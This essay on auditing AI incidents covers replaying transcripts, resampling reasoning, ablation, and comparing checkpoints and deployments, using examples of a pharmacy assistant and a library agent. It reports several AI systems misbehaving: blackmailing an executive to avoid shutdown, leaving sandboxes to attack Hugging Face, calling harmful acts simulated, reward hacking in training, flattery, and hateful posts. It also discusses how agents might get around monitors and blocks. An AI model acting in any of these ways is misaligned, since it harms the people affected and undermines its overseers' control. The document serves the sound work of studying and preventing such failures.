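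A neutral prefill produced a rate of 14 per cent, more than double the original 5.5. This may be chance, or interrupting the model's usual reasoning may make it more cautious. The fair baseline for the other prefills is therefore 14 per cent. The choice of baseline hardly matters for prefills that produced rates of 0 and 100 per cent. But if a prefill had raised the rate from 5.5 to 15 per cent, an auditor without the neutral version could have wrongly attributed the increase to the prefill's content rather than to prefilling itself.

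In one of the more useful experiments, Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason why a fault had made the task impossible. When Anthropic restarted the model from just after its target had shut down, it gave up within four turns in every replay. When restarted from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 per cent of replays. This suggests that the lack of this option was an important cause of the attack. But the edit both let the model stop and promised no penalty, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

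### Testing the reasons inside the reasoning

An auditor can also test whether one sentence of a model's reasoning influenced what came after it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this using a fictional scenario that Anthropic had published earlier. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their reasoning often includes lines about their own survival, so a reader might naturally conclude that they do it to survive.

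Macar and colleagues took 20 blackmail transcripts from each of four models and produced 100 new continuations from each sentence. Deleting a sentence was a poor test, because the model often wrote the same idea again a few lines later. They therefore kept resampling until the idea was gone from the rest of the reasoning, and called the number of attempts this took the sentence's resilience. They then compared outcomes with the idea present and with it absent throughout.

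The sentences about survival took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to the outcomes. The study measures this difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of outcomes have the same proportions. For these sentences it was between about 0.001 and 0.003. When there are two possible outcomes, 0.003 is roughly a change from 50 to 54 per cent in how often one of them occurs. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had larger effects.

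These results weaken the claim that the models blackmailed the executive because they wanted to survive, but don't refute it. The prompt still contained the planned shutdown, which could have influenced the models even if they didn't mention it. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding that isn't definitive. In the library case, removing "test copy" from the agent's reasoning likewise tests whether writing the words mattered. An auditor can test whether being told mattered by removing the words from the librarian's message.

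*Thought Branches* also compared two ways of changing a model's reasoning. One was to insert a sentence that the model would probably not have written at that point, such as a handwritten expression of doubt. The other was to sample many continuations from the model and pick one that expressed doubt. The inserted sentences had effects close to zero on average, and models often ignored them. The sampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

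An auditor who inserts a sentence into a model's reasoning and sees no change may therefore have tested only whether the model ignores sentences that sound out of place. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's edits to tool outputs, because the model doesn't write those. Inserted sentences can also have an effect, as with the prefills that stopped the research model every time.

Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning is responsible for the model's answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and collected cases where it followed the hint without mentioning it. They pasted the first few sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, ran it 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of runs that ended on the hinted answer usually rose gradually. The hint had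 slightly biased many steps. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model checks its work, appeared 30 per cent less often.

If Mythos 5's reasoning was biased in the same way, an auditor who tested its sentences individually might find that none had a measurable effect. The auditor would learn more by comparing restarts from successive points. Suppose the library's agent goes on to delete records in 70 per cent of runs restarted before it looks through the tables, 72 per cent of those restarted after, and 97 per cent of those restarted after "so deleting is safe". The largest increase came during its reasoning about safety. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a related rule, the point of commitment, because rerunning one step also reruns every random choice after it, so a single rate mixes their effects.

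Other methods look for a repair. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces individual steps in a failed run and reruns what follows, to find a small change that makes the run succeed. This helps with fixing a system, but the repaired step may not be where the original fault occurred. Telling the library's agent to print the nine names and ask for confirmation would save the records, even though its mistake came earlier.

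### Rebuilding the incident from the start

An auditor might also want to know whether a newer model would have done the same thing. The quickest test is to give the newer model the old transcript up to the decision point. Anthropic did this for a single turn with nine models. At action 67 of Mythos 5's transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 23 per cent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent and Opus 5 every time. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back.

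These comparisons tend to favour the newer models. Anthropic chose each transcript because a particular model had misbehaved in it, so that model is likely to do badly there. The other models also have to continue from actions they might never have taken. The rates can't be compared across experiments either. Mythos 5 proceeded about 77 per cent of the time in this test, but acted outside its sandbox in only about 45 per cent of the earlier replays from the same point, because the two tests counted different things.

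Anthropic therefore also rebuilt the situation and had each model start from the beginning. Another model acted as an automated auditor and simulated the surroundings, including websites and people. The exercise had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic ran it 150 times and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting a malicious package or breaking into someone else's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent.

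The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between 31 and 33 per cent could easily be chance. The ranking also depends on the scenario. In a second test, where a model could finish ordinary programming work only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in Anthropic's chart, at 70 per cent, while Mythos 5 was at 59 per cent and Mythos 5.1 at zero.

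None of these figures is the rate at which the models would cause harm in real use. That rate depends on how often the situation arises (*s*) and how often the model causes harm when it does (*h*):

rate = *s* × *h*

If *h* is 82 per cent and one real task in 10,000 creates such a situation, the model will cause severe harm in about one task in 12,000. If one task in 10 million does, it will cause severe harm in about one in 12 million. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks and unclear permissions arise together in real use. Its estimate of *h* is probably too high, because the auditor model tried to provoke harmful behaviour and the models ran without the safeguards that customers get.

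In every harmful run, the model had written that its situation was fake in some way. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted the infrastructure as real but described the people or programs in it as bots or actors. Because the models were right that the situation was fake, the test also can't distinguish a model that does harm only when it correctly recognises a simulation from one that wrongly convinces itself that a real situation is simulated, which would be more worrying.

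If nothing goes wrong in a rebuilt scenario, investigators need to check that the scenario could have revealed the problem. Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried it out. An experimental model that Anthropic had trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs. This shows that a model could complete the attack in the simulation, which makes the production models' results stronger evidence than they would be alone.

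### What a replay can't restore

The auditor would need the database as it stood that night to restart the library's agent exactly where it was. *ReplayRCA* restores its environments by repeating every recorded action from the beginning and checking that each result matches the original byte for byte. That works in a small, predictable environment, but an auditor can't restore the internet to its state on the night of an attack and shouldn't repeat the attack to see what happens.

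The auditor can't simply reuse the recorded results, because in an edited run the agent soon takes an action that has no recorded result. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed one option from a web-browsing agent's list of possible actions. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and edited runs only 28 per cent of the time, and the words on the pages it had reached in the two runs overlapped by about half.

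Anthropic used a Claude model to make up the results in its longer replays. The auditor can then see more than the next action, but an invented result can change the behaviour under study. A simulated website might respond too quickly or have descriptions that are too neat, and a model looking for signs of a simulation would find them. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) does not use invented tool outputs, on the grounds that replacing what an agent observes measures a different effect from replacing what it does. Inventing results may still be the best option when the incident was an attack on real companies. The auditor can at least check whether the conclusion holds for the first action after the restart, before any invented result appears.

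Resampling also keeps the earlier part of the transcript fixed. By action 67, Mythos 5 had already left its intended environment, so a replay from that point measures what the model does after leaving. It may be little help in estimating how often the model would leave in the first place.

Sometimes the auditor can't run the model at all. METR, for example, could not query the internal research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". This was a sensible precaution, but it left METR unable to test its conclusions about the agents' motives, for example by checking whether agents would still have attacked if the message board had not asked for help. The encrypted weights still exist, so OpenAI could in principle allow supervised experiments later. The Decoder's *After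 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Even with the right model, an auditor usually can't reproduce a run word for word. Many services accept a seed, a number meant to fix the random choices, but their computers may round calculations slightly differently depending on the hardware and how many other requests they are handling. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything after that token may change. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

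Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, and the outputs did not match in any of four comparisons. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly. With only four comparisons, the true share of matches on the hosted model could be as high as about 53 per cent. They also could not rule out that the provider had ignored the seed.

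This doesn't undermine the library's experiment, which compares rates over many runs and allows for variation between them. But if an auditor changes one word, reruns a hosted model once and gets a different result, the new word may not have caused the difference.

The environment can behave differently on a re-run too, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found in a separate test without a language model. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and ran a fixed script from each. When tools failed 5 per cent of the time, the restored copy behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states. When tools failed 20 per cent of the time, it behaved differently in 20 of the 24. The saved files were identical, but they omitted the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position as well, all the differences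 disappeared.

The five restored copies of each state matched one another every time, so an auditor who compared only those copies would have missed the restoration fault. The auditor has to compare a restored copy with the original run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating the original's actions. In this test the differences never changed the final grade, because the script retried until it succeeded. Nobody knows how much they would affect an agent that decides for itself what to do after a failure.

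### Re-running customer conversations

The pharmacy's case is much easier to replay than a cyberattack because the error was in a single reply and the pharmacy had kept the exact prompt, the summary and the leaflets. It can run the last step 100 times as it was and 100 times with "250 mg per 5 ml" restored to the summary. If the assistant gives the wrong dose 88 times in the first set and 3 times in the second, the missing strength was the main cause. The pharmacy can then repeat the test on its other known cases to see whether the same repair would have prevented most of them.

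Replays of longer conversations soon become unreliable because the customer can't respond to the new replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and then replays the user's remaining messages as recorded. If the pharmacy edited a reply so that the assistant asked the father which strength he had, his next recorded message wouldn't answer that question, because he wrote it in response to the original reply.

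Production logs also contain a realistic mix of situations, which a rebuilt incident lacks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations with identifying details removed, cutting them off, and having a new model write the next reply. Because the conversations come from ordinary use, the share of bad replies is an estimate of how often the new model will misbehave. Developers can check this estimate against the model's behavior after release.

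This addresses the missing *s* in the rebuilt scenario, at least for common problems. It works less well for a model that attacks a company after hours of work, because one reply won't reveal such an attack and a sample of conversations may not contain a comparable task. The conversations must also still exist, and the auditor needs permission to process them again.

### Running a safeguard over an old transcript

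After an incident, a company will want to know whether its safeguards would have prevented it. Running a safeguard over the old transcript can show what it would have flagged, but not whether it would have prevented the harm. That depends on what the model would have done after being blocked, which the transcript doesn't show because nothing blocked the model in the original run.

The difference matters most for safeguards that block one action and let the agent continue, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's recorded actions, but the first denial would have put the model in a new situation, and it might not have taken the later actions in the transcript. Suppose the model responds to each denial with a slightly different version of the same action, and each version independently has a 66 per cent chance of being blocked. The chance that at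 least one of three versions gets through is 71 per cent (1 − 0.66³). If auto mode instead recognises what the versions have in common, it will block them all. The 66 per cent figure is consistent with both cases. Auto mode does ask the user for approval after three denials in a row, which would help if someone was there to respond.

Anthropic re-ran the models a limited number of times from the point where an action was blocked. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely tried to continue, but this offers little reassurance because auto mode would have blocked so few of its actions. Anthropic expects auto mode would have stopped Mythos 5 overall, but says it did not test enough to know how often the model would get around a block. Its view is plausible because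 it saw only simple attempts, but the model might try harder ones in a longer run.

A safeguard that ends the session is easier to judge from an old transcript, because nobody has to predict what the model would do next. Anthropic's classifiers against cyberattacks work this way, and all three versions it tested would have fired within the first 7,000 tokens of each of the three incidents. But they probably fired because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would have prevented the attacks by stopping the whole test, which is why Anthropic leaves them off in such evaluations. Anthropic also ran the classifiers on the models' actions without the instructions, and each one flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in every transcript, including many before the models reached the internet. That is better evidence that the classifiers would stop similar behaviour in ordinary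 use.

Anthropic's newer monitors, which halt a run when a model tries to leave its sandbox, also caught the incidents reliably. But Anthropic built them after the incidents came to light, so this is a weaker test than if the monitors had been built beforehand. A stronger test would be to run the monitors in scenarios their designers had not seen, let the model respond to each intervention, and count how many runs still ended in harm.

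## Separating the model from the system around it

Another parent complains that the pharmacy's assistant recommended 7.5 ml of the stronger medicine. The pharmacy reruns the saved prompt 100 times on the same checkpoint and at the same temperature, and this time the model gives the right dose in every run. The model may have made a rare mistake, or the supplier may have changed something the pharmacy never logged, such as the computers that ran the model that day.

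### Seven sources of one wrong dose

The words "7.5 ml" could have come from almost any part of the system, including routing, which chooses the group of servers that handles a request, and the inference software, which runs the model's weights on those servers and picks each token.

| Part | How it could produce the wrong dose | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An updated model misreads leaflets that the old one read correctly | Give both versions the same prompt |
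| System prompt | A new line demands short answers, so the model stops asking about strength | Remove the line |
| Retrieved text | The search tool returns the leaflet for the weaker medicine | Put in the right leaflet |
| Routing | The request goes to servers set up for a different kind of job | Send the same request to each group of servers |
| Inference software | A fault in the code that picks tokens produces the wrong digit | Run the same weights on the old code |
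| Tools | A dose calculator uses the wrong concentration | Call the calculator directly |
| User input | The parent typed the wrong strength | Correct the strength |

The reply would read the same in all seven cases. An auditor can narrow the list with a record of what changed, when, and for which users. If the wrong doses started on Tuesday afternoon, and only in branches that got a new prompt at lunchtime, the prompt is the obvious thing to test. The comparison in the last column then shows whether the prompt was the cause.

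Developers sometimes publish postmortems, accounts of what failed and how they found it. Several concern ordinary customer traffic, unlike most of the 2026 incident audits.

### Three faults and one set of complaints

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem entirely to faults in the infrastructure that runs the model.

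From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how servers shared work increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A configuration error on 25 August made some servers occasionally produce tokens that made no sense in context. A user who wrote in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, or an obvious syntax error in code. A third fault came from new code for picking tokens, which Anthropic released on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates).

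About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. That is compatible with a rate of 0.8 per cent, because each person sends many messages. If every message had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going astray, the share of people affected after *n* messages would be:

1 − 0.992ⁿ

This reaches 30 per cent at about 45 messages. But the chances weren't independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. Some users were therefore affected much more than others. One of these users could get bad answers each time they retried a question, then start a new conversation and get good ones. They might reasonably conclude that something in the old conversation had confused the model, when the cause was the server.

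The third fault was the hardest to find. The model's calculations run across many chips, and some steps used more precise numbers than others. The steps could produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had patched one form of this in December 2024. In August it fixed this mismatch in precision and removed the patch, which exposed another fault. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault's behavior changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

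An auditor could not have found this even with a perfect transcript, because transcripts don't normally record how many other requests were on the same chip. Engineers settled the question with a short program that reproduced the error on the specialised chips but gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

That evidence was strongest for Claude Haiku 3.5, on which Anthropic confirmed the fault. For Claude Opus 3 it had user reports compatible with the fault, and on Sonnet 4 it could not reproduce it. Anthropic still reversed the change on all three, which was sensible because removing a suspected cause doesn't require proof of a fault. But *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's status notice, had stated on 12 September that an issue, apparently this one, affected Opus 3. The postmortem five days later said only that Anthropic believed the fault could have affected that model.

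Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. The company's standard tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

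Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day the servers' workload changed. Anthropic didn't connect the two straight away because the change looked routine. A change record has to include changes that nobody expects to matter, and someone has to compare it with the complaints.

Customers could check very little of this. A saved reply with Thai characters is good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show which server produced it. Only Anthropic had the routing records behind the 0.8 and 16 per cent figures. Outsiders also couldn't test its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

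### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Something similar happened the next year. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster replies, but users found the tool less intelligent |
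| Old reasoning deleted from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| New line in the system prompt limiting the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Worse programming |

Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic could say early on that the API was unaffected, which suggested that the cause was in the product rather than the model's weights.

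The deletion bug was as misleading as the pharmacy's faulty summary. Claude kept working but had lost its record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and someone reading the whole session on screen would not have seen that the record was missing. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Two unrelated experiments hindered the search, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

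Anthropic examined the system prompt by ablation, which means removing one part at a time and measuring what changes. It had tested the new line for weeks before release and seen no loss of quality. During the investigation it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

That is fairly good evidence, but how good depends on how many tests Anthropic ran. If it ran 40 tests on each of several lines, a few would probably show small drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models. Detecting a small drop also takes many tasks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 67 per cent, a company needs about 3,750 independent tasks under each prompt. Anthropic was right not to wait for more evidence, because reversing the line had little downside.

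Outsiders had better evidence than in 2025, because Claude Code stores session files on users' machines. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 such files, which contained 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for Anthropic's account, though the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims. Her logs could show that Claude's behaviour had changed, but not which of Anthropic's changes was responsible.

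A change in what the software displays can also look like a change in the model. In a reply on StanAngeloff's *Issue*, a discussion thread about Laurenzo's audit, a member of the Claude Code team explained that a setting introduced in February hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting it. An auditor who measured visible reasoning before and after that change would have found a sharp drop even if the model was reasoning as much as ever. The updates blamed in the thread's title date from February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem. The display setting might explain part of what Laurenzo reported, or there might have been another fault that Anthropic did not find.

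### OpenAI's flattering update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a change to the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

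Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new model. This is normally the best way to compare two versions, because the users and their questions should be similar in both groups. The results were good, and so were those of OpenAI's standard tests, although none of the standard tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. The main warning came from some expert testers, who thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

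The A/B test relied on signs of approval, such as thumbs-up ratings and which replies people preferred. People often like being flattered, so flattery could raise the score that was supposed to detect it. Similarly, if the pharmacy judged its assistant by customer ratings, an assistant that agreed with every parent's guess about the dose might score very well.

Restoring the old version is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but the update contained several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that, together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal (the score used in training), which had been limiting flattery. This is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that tested the changes separately.

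To see what such an experiment would involve, suppose the pharmacy shortens its prompt in the same week that its supplier updates the model. It tests all four combinations and gets these rates of wrong doses:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| New model | 2% | 12% |

Changing either the model or the prompt alone raises the rate from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, but changing both raises it to 12 per cent. If the effects simply added up, the rate would be 3 per cent. The other 9 percentage points come from the combination, so they can't be attributed to the model or the prompt alone. Undoing either change brings the rate back to 2 per cent.

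Testing every combination of *k* changes requires 2ᵏ versions. OpenAI named three changes in its update, to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, so a full test would need eight versions, many of which OpenAI would have to train specially. Outsiders couldn't run this test because they had neither the reward signals nor the intermediate versions.

OpenAI's emergency change to the prompt reduced much of the harm, even though the fault was in the weights. An auditor should not assume that a fault lies in whatever part of the system someone changed to fix it.

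### Grok's instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model restored a set of old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

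xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and used ablation to find the instructions responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three that xAI blamed. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these led Grok to go along with hateful posts in the same thread when it should have refused.

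The timing fits xAI's explanation, and ablation is the right method for testing it. But xAI's statement gave no rates, so readers can't tell whether removing the three lines stopped the behaviour or only reduced it. Engadget notes that Grok also produced some Nazi references without any prompting, which are hard to explain as copying a user's tone.

Outsiders also suspected another change. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That instruction isn't among the three lines that xAI blamed. Both this edit and the change xAI blamed came shortly before the posts, so timing alone can't rule out either as the cause. To do that, someone would have to run the same model with each change separately and with both, and only xAI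 could.

The chatbot's own comments don't help, because they are more output from the system under investigation. The Grok account, which had carried the team's statement, also posted replies to users saying that a bug had made Grok echo extremist posts.

Even a perfect ablation would not explain why the three instructions triggered this behaviour in Grok. Another model given the same instructions might have been merely rude. Something in Grok's training must have made it respond to them the way it did.

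### Tracing a habit back to training

A harmless case shows how a developer can follow a behaviour from customer traffic back to training. OpenAI's models had started putting goblins and gremlins into their answers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 came out. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest:

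(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

That pointed to the Nerdy personality, but the cause could have been its instructions, which asked for playful language. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs that didn't, and found that one reward signal scored otherwise similar answers higher if they mentioned the creatures. The creature mentions then spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5.

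OpenAI could do this because it had the reward scores. Someone with only the finished model's transcripts would see the goblins but could not tell whether a reward, the fine-tuning data or the instructions had caused them.

More transcripts from the same checkpoint wouldn't show how training affected the behaviour. Suppose the library's agent deletes records without asking in 30 per cent of tests. The rate might have risen from 5 per cent because training rewarded the agent for finishing quickly, or fallen from 60 per cent because training was gradually correcting the behaviour. Or the agent might have had the tendency before this stage of training and kept it throughout. The final transcripts could be identical in all three cases, but the developer should remove some training tasks in the first case and add more in the second.

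To tell these histories apart, the developer has to compare checkpoints from different stages, which shows when the tendency appeared. To find out why it appeared, the developer has to train copies of the same checkpoint in different ways and compare the results.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in their training records

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched past training runs for earlier versions of the behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to take control of the computer and changed the time, and it was also rewarded.

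OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack, and this kind of probing increased in one of them. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those containing data that should not have been shared, rose sharply.

When a behaviour earns rewards and becomes more common, the rewards are probably the cause, but there are other possible explanations. OpenAI found the cheating largely by searching the agents' reasoning, so a model that became more open about cheating would appear to cheat more. If later training included more broken tasks, there would also be more opportunities to cheat. OpenAI could test whether the rewards were the cause by training two copies of an early checkpoint, one with the flawed tasks and one without. Its report doesn't describe such an experiment.

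Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat, and that version attacked a simulated Hugging Face, which Anthropic's production models never did. This shows that training a model to cheat can lead to such an attack, but not how much that kind of training contributed to OpenAI's incident.

The test itself also contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible, which would have left agents with a lot of time to look for another way.

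The software around the model mattered at least as much. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using a production harness and system prompt could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so their separate effects are unknown. OpenAI's report also attributes the harness to ChatGPT in one place and to Codex, its programming tool, in another, and anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which was used.

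Anthropic's search for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning was less conclusive. It found milder forms in training, such as a model deciding to break a rule because the tests wouldn't check for it. But the rate didn't rise as training went on, and in Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4 per cent of episodes early in training to 2 per cent late. In certain computer tasks, the rate of reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused as taking place in a simulation fell from 0.65 to 0.14 per cent.

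Those falling rates are evidence against the idea that training steadily rewarded biased reasoning. Training could still have contributed, because rewards could have strengthened the habit in a few tasks while weakening it in others. Rates of mild bias may also not predict severe bias. Late in training, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 had nearly the same rate of mild bias, 2.6 and 2.5 per cent, but in Anthropic's tests for severe bias, Opus 4.6 was among the worst models and Mythos 5.1 was the best.

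Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, and the company suggests, but hasn't tested, that this may also have taught its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. A model could learn this without any reward for bias, because the assumption would be right almost every time.

It did test a possible remedy, using tasks designed to teach a model to respect boundaries. In one kind, the model can't complete the task for a legitimate reason and gets a reward only if it accepts this. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training, trained a copy with more of these tasks, and compared it with the final Mythos 5. It scored both for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst:

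| Checkpoint | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 |
| Copy trained with more boundary tasks | 2.8 |

The model trained on the boundary tasks improved by 2.4 points, but the final Mythos 5 improved by 1.1 points through ordinary training, which leaves 1.3 points for the extra tasks. Without that comparison, Anthropic might have credited the boundary tasks with the whole improvement. This is the best evidence in either company's account of how training affected the behaviour, because both models started from the same weights. It shows what reduces biased reasoning, but something else could have caused that reasoning in the first place.

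An earlier comparison is harder to interpret. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with a few early boundary tasks and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between similar training runs. Staff found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. But the released version also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, which might have made the model less likely to check whether it had permission. Comparing the two versions alone can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of leaving out the tasks.

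### When complaints double and the error rate doesn't

To explain a rise in complaints, most companies compare traffic from before and after a change, because they can't train a second copy of the model. This comparison is simple to run, but it is easy to make mistakes.

Suppose the pharmacy's supplier releases a new model on 1 November. Complaints about wrong doses double, from 20 in October to 40 in November, although the assistant handled 100,000 conversations in each month. The new model looks guilty. But the complaint rate depends on three things:

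complaint rate = share of conversations about doses × error rate per dose question × share of errors reported

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Questions about doses | 10,000 (10%) | 16,000 (16%) |
| Wrong doses | 200 (2%) | 320 (2%) |
| Errors that parents report | 10% | 12.5% |
| Complaints | 20 | 40 |

The assistant got 2 per cent of dose questions wrong in both months. More children had colds in November, so more parents asked about doses. A newspaper had also written about the first father's case, so parents who got a wrong dose were more likely to notice and complain. The first change multiplied complaints by 1.6 and the second by 1.25, so complaints doubled.

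The same arithmetic can hide a real fault. If moving the pharmacy's feedback button halved the share of errors that parents reported, the error rate could double without changing the number of complaints.

The pharmacy can't get the last two percentages from its complaints file, so it has to estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of dose conversations from each month, whether or not anyone complained. A better test of the model is to give the same 2,000 saved dose questions to the old and new models, with the same prompt and leaflets, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The mix of questions and the parents' willingness to complain then can't affect the result.

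A model can look better because the mix of personalities in use has changed. Mentions of goblins fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. If Nerdy still accounted for two-thirds of those mentions, removing it would have cut the total by about two-thirds with no change to the model's weights.

People may also use a product differently once it has new features. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that Codex was getting worse. The team attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and to shifts in behaviour over time, some encouraged by features such as compaction. It found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. If compaction led people to run longer sessions, for example, the average session could go worse even if the model handled a session of any given length as well as before.

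A group of users who didn't get the change can help to separate these effects. Suppose the new model went only to the pharmacy's phone app, while its website kept the old one. Complaints from the app rose from 2 to 4 per 10,000 conversations, and complaints from the website rose from 2 to 3. The season and the newspaper story probably account for the rise on the website, so the new model's share of the app's increase is about 1 per 10,000:

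(4 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 1

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the new model. If parents of young children mostly use the app, a bad month for colds would raise complaints about the app more than complaints about the website, and the pharmacy would wrongly blame the model. The pharmacy can avoid this problem by randomly assigning conversations to the old and new models, as long as it then counts wrong doses rather than satisfied customers.

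## Independent review and the evidence each conclusion needs

The pharmacy has finished its investigation and is drafting a letter to the regulator. The draft makes seven claims: the assistant told a father to give his child twice the intended dose; no customer who asked about an adult got a wrong dose; the fault affects about 1 per cent of summarised conversations; the model mistook the medicine for the infant suspension; the missing strength caused the error; the new summariser prevents that error; and the assistant is safe to use.

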